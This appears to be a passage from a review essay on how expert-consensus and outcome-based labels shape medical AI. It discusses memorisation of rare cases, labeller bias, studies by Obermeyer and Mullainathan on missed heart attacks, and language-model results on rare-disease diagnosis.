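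In Feldman's theory, each class consists of many subgroups, a few common and most rare. Images of birds, for instance, vary by species and by whether the bird is close up, among leaves or in the sky. Many subgroups will appear in the training set exactly once. Some of these single examples are outliers that will never recur, while others represent subgroups that will appear again in testing. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so a learner has to memorise them all to do well on the subgroups that recur. Feldman calculates the effect of not memorising them for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples would be the only one from their subgroup. The best possible learner would have an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that didn't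 fit these single examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect in real networks. They trained 2,000 models on random selections of 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the models that had seen a given picture with those that hadn't. About 32% of the training pictures had high memorisation scores. Removing them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. They also found 1,298 test pictures that depended strongly on one training picture, usually one that looked very similar.

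This is good evidence that a large network can learn an unusual case from a single example, contrary to what the average patient argument implies. But those 1,298 pictures are under 3% of the test set, and the training example generally had to be a close match. A single painless heart attack in the training data may help a model recognise a similar case, but not a heart attack whose only sign is a sore throat. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that networks can also combine rare features memorised separately. Its support comes from theory and simple data, so it's hard to say how far this extends to patients.

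Not every kind of model preferentially memorises unusual examples. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate new data, such as images, rather than classify existing data. In its artificial data sets, where each example appeared only once, the models reproduced typical examples earlier in training than rare ones.

Developers can lose the benefit in classifiers by discouraging memorisation, which they have reasons to do. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training picture a meaningless random label and penalised the network for retaining enough detail to predict it. This raised accuracy on new pictures by 1.5 points on ordinary ImageNet but lowered accuracy on a smaller data set. They suggest that memorisation helps when the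 training data contain too few examples of some kinds of picture.

Hospitals may also want to limit memorisation to protect patients' privacy. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, prevents the model from memorising individual labels when the protection is strong. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which differential privacy reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%, and other work in which the private models' mistakes were mostly on atypical examples and outliers. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis, and defines the affected examples by how atypical they are, not just how rare they are.

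The average patient argument therefore holds only under some conditions. A network can't memorise a kind of patient that is missing from its data, and it may fail to learn a rare kind if the network is too small, training stops early or its developers suppress memorisation. It also memorises labels whether or not they are correct. Feldman points out that a learner can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled unusual one. If a panel has labelled a painless heart attack as indigestion, a network that memorises the case will learn it as indigestion.

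### Labellers who seldom see a positive

The people who supply the labels also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, and raise more false alarms when it is common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology tasks and airport baggage screening.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined how the tendency to miss rare cases affects pooled labels. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into blasts, which are cancerous, and other cells. Among students who knew that only 10% of their images showed blasts, the average miss rate was 51.1%. Because these students missed slightly more blasts than they caught, Condorcet's theorem predicts that pooling their votes should raise the miss rate. The rate did rise as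 the researchers increased the number of votes per image from one to seven.

Their main study was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants were platform users, not specialists. Two thirds of the images they saw needed labels, and 20% of those showed blasts. The other third had known answers, and participants learned after each one whether they were right. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. For two groups, 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, and for the other two, 50% did. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

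When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of them. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image reduced this to 28%. Epping and colleagues then trained neural networks on the combined labels, and these missed 24% of the blasts in images they hadn't seen. The networks therefore reproduced most of the labellers' bias but reduced it slightly, much as Goldberg's formulas removed some of the psychologists' lapses.

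Showing people more blasts in the feedback lowered their miss rate and raised the number of false alarms, even though the images they labelled were the same. When blasts were rare in the feedback, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also reduced misses in the pooled labels. An unsure person who has to answer yes or no will say no, but if they can say 40%, that doubt is included in the average.

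The largest gain came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. The formula is ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β, where *p* is the original probability, *f* is the corrected one, and α and β are fitted to the images with known answers. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, an estimate of 30% would become 56%, changing the label from no to yes. Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 58% in the low-feedback group. When the researchers corrected the pooled estimates as well, the labels missed only about 9% of the blasts, with false alarms at about 3%. The networks trained on these labels also had the lowest miss rate of any in the 20% feedback condition.

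The experiment is the most direct evidence that a shared human bias can survive a vote and pass into a model. It concerns rarity rather than atypical appearance, since nothing suggests that these blasts looked unusual, and it doesn't show how strongly specialists would be affected. Correcting the crowd's reluctance to say yes also required images whose answers were already known. A panel with only its own opinions can't estimate α and β.

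### Choosing the likeliest answer

A model can be trained on good labels, learn the right probabilities and still miss every atypical patient in a group, because most classifiers output only the most likely answer. For example, of 1,000 elderly patients who are tired and sweating but have no chest pain, 600 might have an infection, 150 a heart attack and 250 something else. If nothing in the record distinguishes them, the correct probabilities for each patient are 60%, 15% and 25%. A model that picks the most likely diagnosis will output "infection" for all 1,000. It will be right 600 times, more often than with any other answer, but it will miss all 150 heart attacks.

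Changing this would take a different rule for acting on the probabilities, rather than more accurate probabilities. Suppose that missing a heart attack does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test. Testing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. These patients have a 15% chance, so all of them should be tested. For 1,000 patients, that means 850 unnecessary tests, but testing none of them would do as much harm as 3,000 unnecessary tests.

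A low threshold makes errors in the probabilities matter more. Suppose one expert in five would diagnose a heart attack in a patient whose true risk is also 20%. A model trained on vote shares would estimate 20% and recommend the test, while a model trained on the majority labels of nine-person panels would estimate 2% and recommend sending the patient home.

Language models have a similar problem. Lowering the temperature helped the chess models because it suppressed moves that few players made. For the patients above, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the share of answers that name a heart attack from 15% to about 5%, and a temperature near zero would eliminate those answers. The loss matters less if the user asks for a list of possible diagnoses or for the dangerous ones to rule out.

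Doctors often don't choose the most likely answer. On the hard skin images, a majority of the dermatologists in Cino and colleagues' study called 13 of 26 harmless moles melanoma. The researchers think doctors lean towards diagnosing melanoma because missing one is much more dangerous, and they advise anyone comparing doctors with AI to take this into account. A simple count of correct answers scores this caution as error. The same caution can also get into the training data, which would make a model more cautious too.

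Azhir and colleagues would build the caution into training by multiplying each patient's error by a weight that reflects how much the case matters. If every heart attack in the example counted five times, the network would learn to give these patients a 47% chance of a heart attack and a 38% chance of infection, and would name heart attack as the diagnosis. The 47% would no longer be the patient's real risk, so a doctor who needed the real risk would have to convert it back. Somebody also has to choose the weights, and Azhir and colleagues ask who decides that giant cell myocarditis, a rare and often rapidly fatal inflammation of the heart, deserves a weight of 10 and another rare disease a weight of 2. They propose committees like those that write clinical guidelines, and a rule that performance on common cases must not fall below a set level.

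But the extra weight goes to patients labelled "heart attack". A heart attack patient whom the panel labelled as having an infection would count as another infection, at the ordinary weight.

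## The case for training on outcomes instead of expert opinion

Developers can label each training case by what happened to the patient instead of by a panel's diagnosis. When the whole panel has misdiagnosed a patient, counting its votes differently cannot help. In a series of papers and talks, the physician Ziad Obermeyer and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan have argued for labeling by outcome, and with their co-authors they have produced much of the evidence for it.

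In his lecture slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer calls the usual method the "human labels" playbook and gives Google's retinopathy system as an example. He objects that such models copy doctors' mistakes and repeat them wherever a hospital installs the software. Allegretto (2023), in *SIIM*, reports that Obermeyer advised a conference of imaging specialists to start with the question worth asking and look for labels that answer it, rather than start with whatever data are available.

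### What a medical record measures

Training on hospital records instead of a panel's opinions still relies on human judgement. *Lost in Thought* (2017) points out that a stroke appears in the records only if the patient sought care, a doctor ordered a test and somebody made the diagnosis. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) showed how this can distort a model's predictions. They trained a model to predict strokes after emergency visits, and its best predictors included sinusitis and screening for colon cancer. Neither is a likely cause of stroke, but both are common in people who see doctors often, and such people are more likely to have a stroke diagnosed when they have one. Somebody who avoids doctors could get a lower score despite being in equal danger.

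Algorithms trained on such data can therefore "reproduce and even magnify existing errors in human judgment", as Mullainathan and Obermeyer write. A useful outcome label has to depend as little as possible on the judgement the model is meant to improve.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black Americans report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, from stress for example, or from something inside it that the scale doesn't measure. Asking more radiologists wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they would all use the same scale.

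A team that Obermeyer co-led studied 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Each of the 36,369 observations covered one knee at one visit and paired an X-ray with the patient's answers to a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements. The team trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone, without the radiologists' grade. They used 2,877 of the patients for training and the other 1,295 for testing.

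Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the network's score instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Allegretto reports that these results suggest the standard measures leave out causes of pain within the knee.

Pain is subjective, but the network saw only X-rays, so differences in how people describe pain would have acted as noise unless they correlated with something visible in the image. Race might be visible in an X-ray, and a network that could detect it might have learned only that Black patients report more pain. However, the network still predicted pain within each racial group. When it was retrained without any Black patients, so that it could not learn such a link, it still accounted for about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much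 as the grade did. With equally large but diverse training sets, it accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade, so a good label did not make up for missing patients.

The radiologists may have read the X-rays correctly, since they graded the features that the scale covers. The network explained only 16% of the variation in knee pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features it used. If surgeons had used its score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery would have risen from 11% to 22%. The data could not show whether those patients would benefit from the operation.

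### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) applied the same idea to heart attacks, using records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors who suspect a blocked artery can order a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard, or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye to show any blockage. Doctors there ordered at least one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. Of the patients tested, 14.6% then received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery.

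That treatment served as the label for a positive test. The label still depends partly on opinion, because a cardiologist decides whether to insert a stent, but by then the cardiologist has seen the artery and does not have to guess from symptoms. The model learned to predict the label from 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, such as age, earlier diagnoses, old laboratory results and the main symptom. Mullainathan and Obermeyer then applied the model to patients it had not trained on.

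Many of the tests were predictably wasteful. About 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk had a positive test, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Some 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life they could be expected to save, a common limit for value for money. Yet doctors had tested only 38% of the patients in the highest risk group. The average would have hidden both problems, since testing as a whole cost a reasonable $89,714 per year of life.

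The low yields are good evidence of over-testing, because the test results are known. Under-testing is harder to show, because the doctors disagreed with the model about those patients and could see and hear things about them that the model had no data on.

### When the outcome is missing

Test results exist only for patients a doctor chose to test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it is the most serious objection to training on outcomes.

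Suppose that 1,000 patients look the same in the hospital's records. All are elderly, tired and sweating but have no chest pain, and 150 are having heart attacks. The doctors can also see the patients, so they test the 100 who look worst and find 50 heart attacks. A model trained only on the tested patients will estimate a 50% risk for the whole group. That is far too high for the 900 untested patients, since only 100 of them (11%) are having heart attacks. If the developer instead counts all the untested patients as healthy, the model will estimate a 5% risk and treat the decisions not to test those 100 patients as correct. Adding more records of the same kind would not correct either estimate.

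Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the first of these errors in their own work. Taken at face value, their model's risk estimates implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same part of the data. They then added electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to the model for patients who had one. The estimated risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including all the highest-risk untested ones, so the doctors had evidently made good use of the ECG.

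Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model to find groups of patients in whom doctors might have made mistakes, then checked what happened to those patients to see whether the doctors had been wrong. A missed heart attack tends to have consequences within weeks. In the highest of ten risk bands, 15.6% of untested patients died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days, although this band held only 0.15% of all untested patients. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when that risk exceeds 2%, and the top four bands, which held 6.9% of untested patients, were all above that threshold.

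Doctors may have known about the danger and left these patients untested because they thought them too frail for treatment. Frailty would not explain skipping an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and which doctors order for anyone they suspect of heart trouble. Among the high-risk untested patients who had not had even an ECG, 4.3% went on to have a serious heart problem or die. This is lower than the rate for high-risk untested patients in general, so doctors did have some useful private knowledge, but it is still twice the threshold.

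The best evidence comes from comparing patients who arrived during different shifts. The nurses and other staff who first see a patient influence whether a doctor orders a test, and some teams' patients get more tests than others'. A patient's arrival time determines which team they meet, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients across shifts, adjusting for the hour, day of the week and time of year. On average, arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. Among the highest-risk patients, however, the death rate over the following year was 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third.

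This comparison is valid only if nothing else that affects survival differed between shifts. Patients' age, sex, income and risk factors were similar across shifts, though their predicted risk differed very slightly. If the high-testing teams had given better care overall, lower-risk patients should have benefited too, and they did not. The comparison provides no evidence about patients whom even the team that tested most would have left untested, and these may include some of the most atypical.

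Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the same pattern of over-testing and under-testing in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Those records had no ECGs, laboratory results or shift times, so they could not repeat their strongest checks. According to a project description from NBER, an American economics institute, a randomised trial called HeartSpot will put a prediction model of this kind into emergency care and measure whether decisions and patients' health improve. Without results from such a trial, the claim that these models could save lives rests mainly on the comparison between shifts.

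### Why doctors overlooked them

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a pattern in doctors' errors. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Chest pain does make a heart attack more likely, but doctors reacted to it more strongly than the risk justified. A consensus label would remove most of the error caused by carelessness, but not an error that many doctors share.

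Their proposed explanation is that doctors judge by resemblance to a stereotype. They measured how representative a symptom *M* is of a blockage *B* by the ratio Pr(*M* | *B*) / Pr(*M* | no *B*). For example, if 40% of patients with a blockage and 5% of other patients have a symptom, the ratio is 8. Nine symptoms, including chest pain and shortness of breath, had a ratio above 1. Seven, including nausea and dizziness, had a ratio below 1, even though some patients with blockages came in complaining of them.

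They then built a second risk score from the nine representative symptoms alone. Among patients with the same overall risk, those in the top group on this second score were 16.2 points more likely to be tested. Raising a patient's true risk from the middle of the ranking to the 98th percentile would have had the same effect. They also report that 99.4% of the high-risk untested patients were in the fifth of patients whose stereotypical symptoms most understated their risk. This is weaker evidence than the comparison at equal risk, because it partly results from how the measure is calculated. The measure subtracts overall risk from the risk suggested by the nine symptoms, so anybody with a high overall risk tends to end up in that fifth.

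Doctors also considered too little information. The formula that best predicted their testing decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the actual test results used 224. The doctors gave roughly appropriate weight to the main facts but neglected many small ones, such as trends in old laboratory results, that together were quite informative about risk. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had instead thought that clinicians err by making their predictions too complicated. A model trained to imitate the doctors would presumably neglect those small facts too.

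This evidence supports the critics' claim that experts share a blind spot for atypical heart attacks, although Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their analysis of the causes exploratory. Their study may understate the problem because it excluded patients aged 80 or over and those in nursing homes, and Canto and colleagues found that heart attack patients without chest pain tend to be older.

### Judges and their imitators

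Courts have the same missing-data problem, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. An algorithm trained on outcomes therefore learns only from defendants whom judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this in their study of New York bail hearings by using differences between lenient and strict judges.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, the two judges see similar people. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and let the algorithm choose ten more to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, without having to guess what any jailed defendant would have done. In such comparisons, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did.

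The study's largest estimates come from a simulation of all defendants, which requires assumptions about those in jail. It suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The simulation also showed reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These findings matter because judges may care about other things besides court appearances, such as violence or racial inequality, and might reasonably reject an algorithm that ignored them.

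In the same study, the algorithm described earlier that learned to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, and the algorithm trained on outcomes did better still. Both avoided the judges' day-to-day inconsistency, but only the one trained on outcomes could correct mistakes that the judges made consistently. A developer who has only expert labels can hope to remove the inconsistency but has no way to correct the consistent mistakes.

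### Choosing the wrong outcome

An outcome can be as biased as an opinion. Obermeyer et al. (2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a substitute for how ill the patient was. The cost figures were accurate and involved no expert panel, but they were the wrong measure of need. According to Discover's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data*, less money is spent on Black patients' care on average, for reasons that include income, access to care and poor treatment by doctors, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. In slides on the study, Mullainathan (2021) reported that 18% of enrolled patients were Black, and that the share would have been 47% if enrolment had been based on health.

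Treatment can distort outcomes too. In a well-known case, a model trained on hospital records associated asthma with a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma survived more often because doctors had recognised the danger and given them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn that care. Doctors want to know how a patient would fare untreated, but the record shows only how the patient fared with treatment. Predicting something that exists before treatment begins, such as a blocked artery, reduces this problem, but a cardiologist still has to look for the blockage.

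Biopsies have similar limits. Doctors take them only from tissue that already looks suspicious, so a harmless-looking cancer may never get a label, and a pathologist still has to interpret the sample. Accurate labels don't guarantee a good model either, as the shared failures of Cino and colleagues' skin-image classifiers showed.

### Rare cases stay rare

An outcome label corrects the diagnosis of an unusual patient but doesn't add more such patients to the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer started with nearly a quarter of a million visits, but only 5,188 of the visits in their training set included a test. At the average rate, about 750 of those tests would have been positive. A type of heart attack that accounts for one in a hundred would have appeared seven or eight times. Still, if a network memorises single examples, as Feldman argues it must, it matters a great deal that those seven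 or eight are labelled correctly.

Developers can also exclude atypical patients before training begins. One project predicted heart problems within 60 days for 116,764 emergency patients who had all come in with chest pain. Its models could not learn about painless heart attacks from this data, however accurate the outcomes were. Mullainathan and Obermeyer kept everyone who met their age and health criteria, including people who came in with foot complaints or nosebleeds, because a few such patients turned out to have a blockage.

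More recent work continues to use later events as labels. *Multisite derivation of a machine learning algorithm using high sensitivity troponin* (Swedien, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts major heart problems in emergency patients from several sites. The model uses troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A doctor normally has to order the troponin test, so the model may never help patients whom nobody suspects of heart trouble.

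Researchers can use death records to collect outcomes on a much larger scale, without waiting for a doctor to order a test for the disease. In another set of lecture slides, *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, Obermeyer describes a model trained to predict sudden cardiac death from 401,765 ECGs of 119,724 patients, with death certificates as the labels. Between 300,000 and 450,000 Americans die this way each year. An implanted defibrillator can prevent many of these deaths, but doctors are poor at predicting who will need one. According to the slides, 81% of the patients in the model's high-risk group had not previously been suspected of being at risk.

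The researchers then used a second model to see what the first was responding to, by gradually altering an ECG in whatever way raised its predicted risk. The fall after the main spike in the trace became slurred and gradually faded. They turned this into simple measurements, which also predicted sudden death or dangerous heart rhythms in Sweden, Taiwan and California. A panel of cardiologists could not have labeled ECGs by that sign, since they did not yet know to look for it. A death certificate is still partly an opinion, because a doctor or coroner has to decide why the heart stopped, often without an autopsy.

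Data linked to patients' outcomes are hard to get. Allegretto reports that regulatory hurdles and the work of extracting records delayed Obermeyer's ECG project by several years, and that Obermeyer co-founded Nightingale Open Science to give other researchers medical images already linked to outcomes. For a rare disease, finding even a few dozen patients with known outcomes may require records from many hospitals.

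## The case that broad AI models now outperform experts on rare disease

A general language model can learn about a rare disease without those records, because doctors have already written about it. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 7,000 rare diseases are known, each affecting fewer than one person in 2,000. Researchers discover another 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases every year. A hospital that serves a million people will have about one patient with a disease that affects one person in a million. That is too few to train an image classifier, and most of the hospital's doctors will never meet the patient. But if a specialist has published a description of the disease, a language model has probably been trained on it.

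People who hold this fourth view can accept most of the criticism of consensus labels, because they think it applies to narrow systems, which learn a fixed set of answers from one collection of labelled cases. A broad model can name a disease that no local panel has voted on, and if it can search the web, it can look up a disease discovered after its training ended.

Searching seems to help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues' DeepRare system lets a language model search medical literature and run other diagnostic programs. On five public collections of rare-disease cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked the right disease first 26% of the time by itself and 55% of the time when it ran DeepRare. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies and found a smaller difference, between 35.4% for language models alone and 52.5% for models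 with search, tools or extra training.

Extra training on a limited set of diseases is a poor substitute for breadth. One system in that review, MINT, was right 47.6% of the time on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on diseases outside it. A model that simply looked things up got 13.8% on the unfamiliar diseases. Breadth also seems to matter in the original training. Zhao and colleagues were surprised to find that general models outperformed models specialised for medicine.

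### Five physicians and the same list of symptoms

In DeepRare, a language model, by default the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, first has the doctor's notes converted into standard terms for signs and symptoms. It then searches papers, websites and a database of earlier patients, runs existing diagnostic programs, and drafts a list of diseases. It looks up each disease on the list and checks whether it fits the patient. If it rules them all out, it goes back to collect more evidence.

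Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. They had excluded 37 of the original 200 patients because physicians judged that the patients' notes contained too little information. DeepRare and the five physicians received the same list of symptom terms and no genetic data. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but no AI. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians. It ranked the right disease in its top five in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians.

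If a doctor had followed only DeepRare's first suggestion, about 105 patients would have had the right diagnosis and 58 a wrong one, or roughly one wrong diagnosis for every two right ones. The full lists, with five names for each of the 163 patients, contained 815 names. About 128 of these were right, so each right name came with more than five wrong ones. The physicians could give shorter lists when they felt confident, which probably lowered their top-five score a little.

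This is a fair test of naming a disease from a list of symptoms, but that is only part of a doctor's work. A physician who meets the patient can look for a sign that nobody wrote down. The 54.6% is the average for individual physicians. Pooling diagnoses usually improves accuracy, so the five together might have matched DeepRare, but Zhao and colleagues don't report a combined score.

### Patients whom specialists had not diagnosed

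Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI tried a harder task. They used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model to reanalyse genetic data from 376 patients after specialists had analysed it without finding a cause. The study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how it worked.

For each patient, the team gave the model standard symptom terms, age and sex, and sometimes a clinician's notes. Instead of raw DNA, the model received a table of genetic variants that existing software had already filtered. The table showed how rare each variant was, its likely effect on the protein, whether a public database listed it as harmful, and usually whether the parents carried it. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it. At least two reviewers checked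 each candidate, which counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant and the clinical team had told the family.

Physicians reached 18 diagnoses this way, or 4.8% of the 376 cases. Ten were among 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, four among 61 people with neuromuscular disease, two among 15 young people with early psychosis, and two among 200 children who had died suddenly. Somebody outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the team's records didn't include them. The other 11, or 2.9% of cases, were new.

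Some of these diagnoses were impressive. One patient with early psychosis was missing a piece of chromosome 22, which the variant table did not list as the cause. The model inferred the deletion from a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome and the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Further sequencing confirmed it. Another patient, Kyra, began losing muscle strength at nine and received her diagnosis about a week before her 28th birthday.

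The study didn't measure how much work the wrong leads created for reviewers. If the model had offered one wrong explanation for each of the other 358 patients, reviewers would have checked about 20 wrong explanations for every diagnosis. The true figure could be lower, since the model sometimes reported no answer. Reviewers used the model's confidence scores to help decide where to look first. In earlier tests on solved cases, those scores averaged 85.6 out of 100 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer.

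The researchers chose these patients because specialists had failed to diagnose them, so the result leaves out the specialists' successes and should not be read as 18 to 0 against them. The model was also tested on patients who already had a diagnosis. Of 57 with neuromuscular conditions, it found the right answer in both of two runs for 45 and missed it at least once for the other 12. It did better on a mixed set of rare conditions, with 48 out of 51.

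Reanalysing old data can also solve cases without a language model, usually because researchers have since reported new links between genes and diseases. *Missed diagnoses*, a paper on cases solved by the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for patients with unexplained illnesses, cites yields of 10% to 23% from reanalysis at two large commercial laboratories. The laboratories' patients had probably had fewer previous reviews than the Boston patients.

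*Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* offers a closer comparison. It describes a European project that ran fixed database queries on 4,411 well-studied but undiagnosed cases and had solved 120 of them (2.7%), with others still under investigation. The queries returned about 6,400 variants, or 1.45 per case and more than 50 per solved case. Experts then narrowed these down in bulk, and 21.2% of the cases they prioritised were solved. The Boston yield is somewhat higher, at 18 diagnoses in 376 patients, but nobody reanalysed those patients without the model, so it's unclear how many of the diagnoses a simpler method would have found.

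*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) included a human comparison. The study covered 90 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who had eventually received a diagnosis, after a median search of 7.6 years. The researchers gave two language models the clinical summary that the network uses at intake, including any earlier genetic results but no list of candidate genes, and asked for ranked lists of possible genetic and non-genetic diseases. Physicians then scored each list without knowing which model had written it.

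GPT-4o's lists included the exact diagnosis for 12 patients (13.3%), and lists from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, included it for nine (10.0%). The network's physicians had diagnosed five (5.6%) by clinical review. For another nine patients, GPT-4o named the right condition but not the genetic subtype. The answers cost about three cents each.

The comparison is less rigorous than it looks. A model got credit for the right disease anywhere on its list, while the historical figure counts diagnoses that physicians had made. The physicians had also worked on some of these cases years before the models existed, with less published research to draw on. The statistical test treated 5.6% as exact although it rests on five patients, so the advantage is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. Shyr and colleagues don't say how long the lists were, but the example in their paper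 names three diseases. At three per patient, GPT-4o would have produced about 21 wrong names for each right one.

### Microsoft's simulated consultations

Microsoft's MAI-DxO shows the largest advantage over doctors. It has a language model play several physicians who discuss a case and decide what to do next. The model had to ask for information, whereas in the Boston and Shanghai studies it received everything at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the system, describes how Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI sees a short summary and then requests details from a second model, the gatekeeper, which reveals a finding only if asked. The score depends on the final diagnosis and the cost of visits and tests.

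*Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that, in the version published in Science in October 2026, MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of these difficult cases and physicians on 36.1%. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. The system's tests would also have cost half to a third as much as the physicians'. Each side gave one final answer per case, so the scores don't show how many wrong diagnoses either side pursued first.

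The physicians were generalists who worked alone with reference materials. Specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison included neither. A general physician who scores 36% on a journal's hardest cases would usually refer those patients to someone else, but the exercise did not reward referrals.

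Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the difficult cases by itself. Adding MAI-DxO raised that score by only about four points and made no significant difference on the emergency cases. MAI-DxO helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. The GPT-5 result supports the argument from breadth more directly than DeepRare does, because a recent general model needed little help once it could ask for the facts of a case.

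The emergency scores depend on some doubtful labels. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed the recorded diagnoses for 71 of the cases in that collection and corrected 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed diagnoses are wrong equally often, a perfect diagnostician would match only about 82% of them. A score of 80% might therefore mean that the system is nearly perfect, or that it sometimes repeats the hospital's mistakes. Label errors alone probably can't explain the 33-point gap, but they make its exact size unreliable. If a requested finding was missing from the record, the gatekeeper could also make one up to fit the case.

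None of these studies tested a model against several experts working together on the same case. The Boston patients had been through multidisciplinary review, but the study included only those whom the review had failed. The results support a claim about individual doctors better than one about expert consensus.

### Older software for rare diseases

Hospitals and genetics laboratories had diagnostic software for rare diseases long before chatbots. Exomiser, one of the most widely used programs, compares a patient's symptom terms with a profile of each known disease. If the patient's DNA has been sequenced, it also ranks the genetic variants. Exomiser doesn't learn from a panel's votes on individual patients, so it is another way to deal with the shortage of cases.

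*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared Exomiser with seven language models on 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases. Exomiser and the models received only the patients' symptoms and basic facts such as age and sex. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Exomiser's top ten included the right disease in 58.5% of cases, compared with 36.8% for o1-preview.

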